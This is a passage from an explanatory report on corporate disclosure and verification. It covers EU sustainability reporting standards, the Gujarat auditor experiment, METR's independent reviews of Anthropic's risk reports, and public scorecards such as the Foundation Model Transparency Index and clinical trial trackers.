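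The study also shows how a change in the sample can look like a trend. Average report length fell from 115 pages to 95 in a year, mostly because the second year's sample had more Nordic companies and fewer from countries where companies report later. Among the 554 companies in both years' samples, the average fell only from 108 pages to 103.

EFRAG drafted the standards, so it has an interest in showing that they work, though it published plenty of unflattering results. A more serious limitation is that the study counts what companies disclosed and doesn't test whether the disclosures are comparable. Researchers could test this by giving several companies' reporting teams the same invented facts and comparing the figures they report.

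Both editions of EFRAG's study cover companies that were already using the ESRS, so they can't show what changed when the standards were introduced. Müller compared the first CSRD reports with earlier ones. The CSRD reports were 22% longer on average, though some companies doubled the length of their reports and others shortened them. The new reports also had more tables and figures, fewer pictures and more negative wording, and most followed a common structure. By contrast, Boiral had sorted 1,258 photographs from the GRI reports and found that about ten showed pollution.

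The change in tone is encouraging, but it doesn't show that companies now disclose their worst events. Nobody seems to have compared the new reports with outside sources, as Boiral did with earlier ones. That would be the most useful test of completeness, because counting the data points a company filled in can't reveal an event it left out.

### What investors expected

If investors value comparable reports, share prices should rise when the EU moves towards a common standard. *Do investors value mandatory sustainability reporting standards?* (Michelon, 2026) summarises a study in which Michelon and colleagues tested this using four events in the development and adoption of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). They measured each company's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price beyond what they would expect from the wider market, over three days around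 each event.

The average abnormal return was 0.301%, or about €17.8 million for the average company. It was higher for companies whose earlier reports had been poor and where companies had previously reported in very different ways. This pattern is more informative than the average because standardisation should help most in these cases. Companies with poor environmental records gained less, perhaps because investors expected the reports to expose them.

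The researchers also found that share prices fell around events that weakened or delayed the standards, although Michelon advises caution. There were only four events, and other news during the same days could have moved prices. The study also measures investors' expectations, which may have been wrong. It can't show how useful the standards were to employees, campaigners or people living near a factory, who also read these reports.

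### Cost, box-ticking and false precision

Cost has been the objection with the most political effect. A 2026 directive, Omnibus I, cut the number of companies that must report to only those with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). EU countries have until March 2027 to write this into national law.

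The EU has also shortened the standards. EFRAG's draft revision removed 61% of the compulsory data points, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). The Commission adopted an amended version in July, which entered into force on 10 November 2026 and applies to financial years starting in 2027 or later. IPE reported that the revision also drops all the optional data points but keeps double materiality.

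EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies about a third of their reporting costs over five years, or €3.7 billion, and about €4.7 billion including savings for their suppliers and other business partners. It described the benefits of the reports mainly in words because they are hard to price, which makes the information that readers lose easy to overlook.

Cutting data points doesn't necessarily make reports less comparable. If only 7% of companies answer a question, readers lose little when it is removed, and companies may answer the remaining questions more carefully. New choices for companies are more worrying. The European Commission added the option of financial or operational control to EFRAG's draft. It also added provisions from Omnibus I that let companies leave out certain information, including some that could seriously harm their commercial position. Such a rule can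 protect legitimate secrets, but it can also let companies hide bad results, as publication costs do in Verrecchia's model.

The transition to the revised standards may make reports for the 2026 financial year less comparable than those for 2025. Every company will be following the ESRS, but each can use the old standards, the revised ones, or the old ones with some of the new exemptions.

Critics also worry about box-ticking, where companies fill in a form without changing or revealing much. *Are Businesses Embracing the ESRS*, by Frank Bold, a group that campaigns on company reporting, warned that box-ticking could distract companies from essential information. EFRAG's study gives this worry some support. Of the companies that considered supplier relations material, 81% said they used environmental or social criteria to choose suppliers, but most mentioned only a code of conduct that suppliers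 sign, and few described what happens to a supplier that breaks it.

Better questions can reduce box-ticking. A company can easily say yes when asked whether it has a policy, but has to reveal more when asked how many suppliers it dropped last year for breaking it. The revised ESRS favour figures over text and tell companies to leave out most information that isn't material. Both changes should help, although the second depends on companies judging materiality fairly.

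A third objection is that standard figures look more exact than they are. Larch's 80,000 tonnes came from an industry average, but in a database it would look as exact as a meter reading. Labelling the figure as an estimate would help, and so would correcting earlier years when the method improves. Müller found many such corrections to emissions figures and took them as a sign of better data. But because of these corrections, a reader who compares this year's figure with the one in last year's report may see a change that never happened.

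Boiral and Henri discuss a more radical version of this objection, that sustainability is too vague to measure. This is a good argument against reducing a whole report to one score, but a much weaker one against a data point such as the fuel a company burned or the fines it paid.

### Was it the standard or the enforcement?

The CSRD introduced common data points, compulsory checks and stronger enforcement rules together, so if reports improve, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. Financial accounting offers better evidence, because many countries adopted the same international accounting standards (IFRS) but only some strengthened enforcement.

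Christensen, Hail and Leuz used this difference in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (2013). Earlier research had found that shares became easier to trade after countries made IFRS compulsory, and many people credited the standards. Christensen and colleagues collected data on 56 countries from 2001 to 2009 and surveyed regulators and accountants to find out when each country had substantially changed how it enforced its reporting rules, such as by creating a supervisory agency or starting to review companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint.

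They measured liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. One measure is the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the share. Dealers widen this gap when they fear the other side of a trade knows more than they do, so reliable reports should narrow it.

| Setting | New accounting standard? | Stronger enforcement? | Change in liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Rose 18–23% |
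| Countries that adopted IFRS without changing enforcement at the time | Yes | No | No clear change |
| IFRS countries that changed enforcement at another time, such as Sweden and Hong Kong | No, already adopted | Yes | Rose about 16% |
| Japan | No | Yes | Rose about 15% |

Better legal systems, which might have led companies to apply the new standards properly, don't seem to explain the gains in the five countries in the first row. Christensen and colleagues found little or no gain in other countries with strong legal systems that adopted IFRS without changing enforcement.

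Another test used companies that had chosen IFRS before it became compulsory. The new rule barely changed their own accounts, but it made their competitors' accounts easier to compare with theirs. These companies gained only in the five countries that also strengthened enforcement. If comparability had been the main benefit, they should have gained wherever IFRS became compulsory.

The evidence that enforcement mattered is strong but not conclusive. Countries may have reformed auditing or other parts of their reporting systems at the same time, and they chose whether and when to act. The enforcement changes also differed between countries, and the researchers had to judge which ones were substantial. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, thought the results pointed to a role for both enforcement and the standards.

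The results may also understate what a common standard can do for sustainability reports. The five countries already had detailed accounting rules, some of them close to IFRS, so the new standards may have changed fairly little. Before the ESRS, companies had no single compulsory set of sustainability measures, so a standard had much more to improve. Liquidity is also only an indirect sign of comparability, because accounts could become easier to compare without making shares noticeably cheaper to trade.

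*An Overview of Corporate Sustainability Reporting Legislation in the European Union* cites recent reviews that found ambiguous evidence on the effects of sustainability reporting mandates. It argues that such mandates need detailed requirements, severe penalties and strict enforcement to keep companies from using the reports mainly to improve their image.

Some countries wrote the CSRD into national law later than others, which could allow a test like the one for IFRS. EFRAG's samples give an early hint of what happens without a legal duty. Of the 656 companies in the first sample, 102 were missing from the second. Some had probably published too late or not yet in English, but EFRAG notes that others, in countries that had not yet adopted the directive, had stopped publishing checked statements.

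## What do audits add to a disclosure?

Companies that follow the ESRS have to pay an outside firm to check their reports, but a report can pass any one kind of check and fail the others. An auditor might only confirm that every required item is there, or might also compare the figures with the evidence behind them or judge whether that evidence supports the company's conclusion.

Library staff at ClinicalTrials.gov mostly do the first kind of check, while European notified bodies also compare a device's public summary with the confidential file. The third kind is harder. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, attempted it in May when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence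 included a staff survey.

METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, so even a correct count would not have supported the conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

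Anthropic's report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers who knew only that METR had reviewed the report could easily have assumed that the review covered this question.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Professional auditors offer two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor reports that it found nothing to suggest the disclosure is materially wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states its opinion that the disclosure is right in all material respects. Auditors of annual financial accounts work to the higher level, which still falls short of certainty.

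Suppose a haulage company reports 50,000 tonnes of emissions from diesel. The two auditors would do roughly the following.

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Ask staff how they collected the fuel data | Also test whether the company's controls would catch a wrong entry |
| Total | Compare it with last year's total and the distance driven | Also trace a large sample of entries to invoices and fuel meters |
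| Site visits | Few or none | Several depots that the auditor chooses |
| Calculation | Confirm that the method is a recognised one | Redo the calculation |

An auditor's chance of finding errors depends heavily on the sample size. If 3% of the fuel entries are wrong, an auditor who traces ten of them has a 26% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰), while an auditor who traces 100 has a 95% chance.

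But neither would notice that the company had left out a whole depot, because both took their samples from the company's own entries. To find omissions, an auditor has to start from another source, such as the fuel supplier's list of deliveries. For a system card, the auditor would start with the developer's log of every test it ran and look for each test in the card.

The CSRD requires only limited assurance. The EU had planned for a possible move to reasonable assurance, but dropped the idea in Omnibus I.

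Even reasonable assurance doesn't make two reports comparable, because the auditor judges each report against the criteria its author used. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, an auditor could correctly confirm both hacking scores, even though one company allowed a single attempt per task and the other allowed ten. Readers might even be more inclined to put the two scores in one table because an auditor had approved both. Audits help with comparability only when auditors hold every company to the same method.

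### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to get an environmental audit every year. Auditors measured the plants' emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

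Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The two-year trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the usual one. The new system had four parts:

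- Plants could no longer choose their auditors, because the researchers assigned them at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff returned to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

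The researchers also had independent readings from plants under the usual system, so they could tell how often each group of auditors had reported falsely.

Auditors under the usual system often reported false readings. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, whereas independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of their readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, which would leave them at roughly 6% of readings.

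Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial, and they were more truthful at the plants in the new one, where their incentives were different. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked just by attracting more honest or more skilled people.

In a separate survey at the end of the trial, plants in the new system also had lower emissions than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could close a plant and tended to save its toughest penalties for extreme cases. The same audits might have reduced emissions much less if the regulator had been unable to impose such penalties.

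The researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, so these effects can be attributed to the new system as a whole. But every plant in the new system got all three changes, so the study can't show how much came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or back-checking their work. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect either, because auditors may have needed time to learn that the back-checks were real.

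The parts might even work only in combination. Suppose an auditor gains b from a false report, and loses L if a back-check exposes it, which happens with probability p. Lying pays when:

b > p × L

In an invented example, an auditor who lies gains 50 by keeping a grateful client but loses 100 if exposed, and there is a 20% chance of a back-check. Back-checks alone don't stop the lying, because the gain of 50 is more than the expected loss of 20. Random assignment reduces the gain to 10, the size of a bribe, but alone it doesn't stop the lying either, because without back-checks the auditor has nothing to lose. With both, the gain of 10 is less than the expected loss of 20, so the auditor tells the truth. In this example, a trial of either measure alone would have shown no effect.

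The trial showed that an audit can be nearly useless to a regulator if the audited company controls the auditor's income. It didn't measure what audits achieve compared with having none, because all the plants had audits of some kind. In 2015, after the trial, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, describes another experiment in Gujarat that roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants. Inspectors caught more violations, but the plants' average emissions barely fell.

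The back-checks worked because a second person could measure the same chimney by the same method and compare the reading with a legal limit. An outsider could check a benchmark score in a similar way if the developer provided the same model and settings. But no one can repeat a measurement to check a developer's judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low.

### Does assurance improve sustainability data?

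The evidence on sustainability assurance is much weaker, because companies that buy it voluntarily probably differ from those that don't. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (2018), Brian Ballou and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of its effects and found that companies with assurance were more likely to correct figures from their earlier reports.

The higher number of corrections suggests that assurance uncovers errors, since a company that nobody checks can leave its mistakes in place indefinitely. It isn't proof, because a company that takes its data seriously might both hire an auditor and look for mistakes itself. Corrections also don't include errors that nobody found.

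Assurance seems to do less for completeness. An outside party had checked 19 of the 23 reports in Boiral's study, yet the companies had left out or obscured most of their bad news. An auditor who starts with the company's text and traces its figures back to their sources is unlikely to find a price-fixing case that the company never mentions.

EFRAG's 905 statements can't show what audits add, because all of them were checked by outsiders. Researchers could learn more by having two auditors check the same companies, one working under the usual terms and one accountable to a central fund, and comparing their findings.

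### Four levels of assurance for AI

Nobody has run a trial like Gujarat's on AI companies, and the field is still working out what an audit should involve. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more isn't enough, because many details are rightly confidential and others mean little to readers without expertise.

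The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which it considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as the minimum for frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company, including those from models used only internally. The paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

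Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything material. That is very hard, because they would need some way to know that they had seen everything relevant.

Limited and reasonable assurance describe how sure an auditor is about one defined disclosure, whereas higher AI levels both require more evidence and widen the subject of the audit. Two audits at level 2 could therefore still cover different things. Brundage and colleagues do recommend a standard structure for audit reports, covering scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions. They also want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, because a developer can modify a model within days of an audit.

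Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. They also know better than most people what access evaluators get.

### What evaluators don't report about themselves

Readers need to know how an evaluator worked to decide how much to trust it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier AI models, from 2023 to February 2025, on how well they described the evaluation itself, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 on each item. Developers wrote some of the reports and outside evaluators wrote the others.

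The reports explained fairly well what the evaluators had tested and how, but they were much worse at describing the conditions of the testing. Only seven of the 20 specified any of the evaluators' resources, such as the type of access to the model, computing power or time, and none of the seven got full marks for it. These details matter because finding nothing dangerous in two days is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in two months.

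Only three reports, all from developers, covered how the company had chosen the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even these tended to describe contracts with the people who provided human baselines rather than with the evaluation team. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes) covered any of these, although independence is the main reason to prefer outsiders' findings.

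Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a report with a zero may describe work by an independent team. The scoring was coarse and the sample small. But the rules did little to prompt evaluators to say more. Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents, eight called for disclosure about matters such as selection and conflicts of interest, and two called for disclosure about access.

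Some reports have since improved. In September 2026, METR (2026) opened its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 with a note on independence, disclosing that it had worked unpaid and that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The terms of an audit can vary widely even when the same evaluator reviews the same company, as METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August report. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

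| Subject | What the evaluators relied on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's research abilities (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests of their own | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report (October) | The internal report alone | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
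| How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research (November) | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |

For the November assessment, METR's team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team could also see scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team neither asked to try those models nor was given the chance.

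Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published part of the evidence, a composite of many benchmarks, gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

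One disagreement was about a phrase in the public version of Anthropic's August report, which stated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private text that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that text was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

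METR could object to Anthropic's sentence because it had read both versions and saw that the public one sounded more certain than the company was. An auditor who only checked figures against evidence would have approved the sentence, because 1.97 is less than 2.

Readers can't check METR's own conclusions nearly as well. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts and details of what might slow the research down. But METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. In Dye's model of disclosure, this is valuable because a company can no longer pass off a hidden result as one that never existed.

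METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this check before METR had reached a conclusion, so METR's assessment did not verify the split. The allocation of computing power is one of three subjects in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also promises that outside evaluators will monitor such measures.

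### Independence, access, cost and confidentiality

METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the November assessment but no other payment, so it avoided the fees that compromised Gujarat's auditors. But Anthropic still chose the evaluator and could decline its requests, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on access has some of the same reasons to be lenient as one that depends on fees.

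Personal ties are another concern. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a move from Anthropic to METR. Such moves give evaluators people who know where to look, but Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in either direction.

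*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic two months after the essay appeared in September, which shows that the evaluators were willing to criticise the company. The point about authority still stands, because METR could complain about the redactions but couldn't reverse them.

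Anthropic has since described better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), which announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) reports that the company gave up its right to block publication. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the November assessment, which METR had begun in August.

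Anthropic gives serious reasons for keeping some evidence private. It says that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast might well agree that such information should stay secret. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more for any given passage.

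In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He also wants Congress to see the full version. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest a redacted report for the public and a complete one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Someone with authority could then judge the redactions without competitors seeing the details.

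Deep audits also take a lot of skilled work. For the November assessment, METR needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. Copying Gujarat's random assignment would require several evaluators able to do such work and willing to go wherever a central body sent them. A central fund could pay for more such evaluators, but until they exist, each developer will probably keep choosing from a short list of organisations it already knows.

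## Do public scorecards make companies disclose more, and more alike?

METR could examine Anthropic's private evidence only because Anthropic gave it access. Anyone can score what companies have published, without their permission and at much lower cost, but the scorer mostly sees what companies have chosen to reveal.

A scorecard might still change what companies reveal. The scorer applies the same criteria to every company, shows each one a draft score, gives it time to respond and publishes the results. Buyers, investors, journalists and lawmakers can then press the companies with the lowest scores, and employees who already wanted to publish more can point to what is missing. A scorecard could also make companies benefit less from staying silent. In the economic models, a company can hide a bad result if some readers assume an undisclosed result is average, and a visible zero for "not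 disclosed" makes that mistake less likely.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recounts an encouraging example from face recognition. In 2017, researchers showed that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested those three, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered. The first three had narrowed their gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the first three had a year earlier, so general progress in the technology doesn't explain the improvement. But the comparison covered only five companies, and the improvement was in products rather than disclosures.

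### How the transparency index awards points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies the idea to disclosure by scoring companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. A Stanford-led team has published the index three times. When it launched in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

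The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. About a third cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power. Another third cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and the rest cover how people use it. One indicator, for example, is whether the company names the supplier of its computing power. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024 and nobody in 2025.

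Two members of the team score every indicator separately, then discuss any disagreements and send the company its draft scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies clarified, corrected or updated about 19 disclosures each during these exchanges, and that their scores rose by almost ten points on average before publication.

In 2023, the team searched for public information on ten companies, which scored an average of 37 points. For the 2024 edition, it kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports. Of the 19 companies it approached, 14 agreed, and they averaged 58 points. On average, each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points, the average would have been about 44.

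Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs and Writer published the carbon emissions from building their models, and AI21 Labs released its first model card for the model the team was scoring. Other information was easier to give, such as statements from several companies that they hadn't used outside workers to label data. OpenAI made only one new disclosure, about why it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text, and gained one point overall.

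The request for a report may have done more to increase disclosure than the earlier ranking did. Six of the 14 companies were not in the 2023 edition, and they averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight that were. If embarrassment over a poor public score had been the main cause, those eight should have led by more. But the newcomers may also have scored well because they could have studied the first edition, and because companies that volunteer are probably more open than those that refuse.

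### How much of the fall in 2025 was real?

In 2025, the average fell to 40.7, close to where it had started. But the team had changed which companies and indicators it scored, so the averages make the decline look larger than it was.

Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average score fell from 55 to 49, which accounts for about 6 points of the 17-point drop. The rest came from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

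Six companies have been in every edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The six companies still scored higher in 2025 than in 2023, but only because of AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had the lowest scores in 2023. The other four averaged 44.5 in 2023, about 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025.

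Even these comparisons mix changes in disclosure with changes in the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. The team wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities with a term as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it trained for. An unchanged disclosure could therefore lose points. Scoring the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators would separate the two effects.

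Some of the decline was certainly real, because companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data or the energy it used. Meta had said it used 16,000 chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total computing hours, and it published no technical report.

Companies became less willing to take part, too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The team compiled reports for six companies that hadn't written their own, and these averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that had. The lower scores may partly reflect that companies that refuse are more secretive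 anyway, but the team also can't find facts that nobody has published. Much of the gain in 2024 had depended on voluntary cooperation, which many companies withdrew within about a year.

The index doesn't seem to have made companies more alike in how much they disclose. Scores for the nine companies in both editions ranged from 41 to 75 in 2024 and from 18 to 95 in 2025, when IBM got the highest score in the index's history. But the answers companies did give became more standardised. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the example answers they provided for each indicator for the first time. IBM followed these examples almost throughout.

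No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of the training documentation for 41 model releases, searched for reports until the end of August and still used indicators from the 2025 edition.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or AI governance, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

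| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | F |
| xAI | 14 | F |
| Z.ai | Not included | D− |

The eight companies that appear in both indexes rank in a fairly similar order, although the indexes measure different things. DeepSeek is the clearest example of the difference. The Stanford team gave it points for disclosing technical facts such as its computing hardware, but it has no published safety framework, which a safety panel penalizes heavily.

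Reviewers can recognise when a long policy commits a company to very little, which is hard to do with yes-or-no indicators. But they could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed a company was mediocre or that they were split between high and low grades.

Some of the criteria reflect the institute's campaigning. Companies get credit for completing its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which it organised, against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still publish excellent test results.

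Of the eight companies graded in the previous edition, Meta got a higher grade, four got lower grades and three stayed the same. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey. These results give little sign that repeated grading has produced steady improvement. They don't show that the index failed, however, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and companies might have done worse without the index.

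A third scorecard gave higher scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for choosing models in the public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for, and they averaged 64%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose weights anyone can download, got about 74%, while the Stanford team had given OpenAI 35 out of 100 for o3. The scores differ because both the models and the questions differ, so a company with several scores can advertise whichever one suits it.

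### Naming universities with overdue trials

Researchers at Oxford built a much simpler scorecard, the EU TrialsTracker. For every sponsor of drug trials on the European register, it shows how many finished trials should have results and how many do. In *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022) used it to follow 20 British universities. The average university had posted results for 29% of its due trials in October 2018 and 91% by June 2021.

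Those averages count every university equally, even one with a single trial. Adding up the individual figures gives 119 of 232 due results posted in 2018 (51%) and 737 of 796 in 2021 (93%). The share rose less than the averages suggest, but the number of posted results grew sixfold. The number of due trials also more than tripled. Some trials had newly finished, and universities may have corrected old entries that wrongly showed a trial as still running, which the tracker can't detect.

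Universities were under pressure from more than the tracker. In January 2019, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies, telling them to post missing results by the summer and warning that persistent offenders might have to explain themselves at a public hearing. Campaigners, including some of the people who wrote the study, were also pressing universities.

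The tracker alone probably wouldn't have been enough. It also covered sponsors elsewhere in Europe, where the reporting rate was only 28% in an assessment of 26 major research institutions. In the United States, a similar tracker went online in early 2018, but DeVito and colleagues found no improvement in on-time reporting by September 2019, when the legal penalties had still not been used. British universities were also scored publicly, but they had a deadline too, and a politician was going to check whether they met it.

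British universities improved mainly on what that politician was checking. By October 2020, they had posted results for only 10.2% of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry the letters didn't mention. The law didn't require results to be reported for many of those trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raises the concern that universities' efforts may reach only the small minority of trials on the European register.

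It isn't clear that the universities changed their habits for good. In 2020, six of the 20 still had no policy requiring researchers to post drug trial results on the European register. Keestra and colleagues suggest that universities had concentrated on clearing the backlog. Reporting was still high in June 2021, more than two years after the letters. But British sponsors haven't been able to add new trials to that register since Brexit, so it has no record of whether universities reported the results of later trials.

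### Thirty days to improve a score

The Good Pharma Scorecard was a more direct test of what happens when companies can raise their scores before they are published. In *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices*, Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019) rated large drug companies on how well they shared individual participants' trial data with outside researchers. They sent each company its score and gave it 30 days to change its practices.

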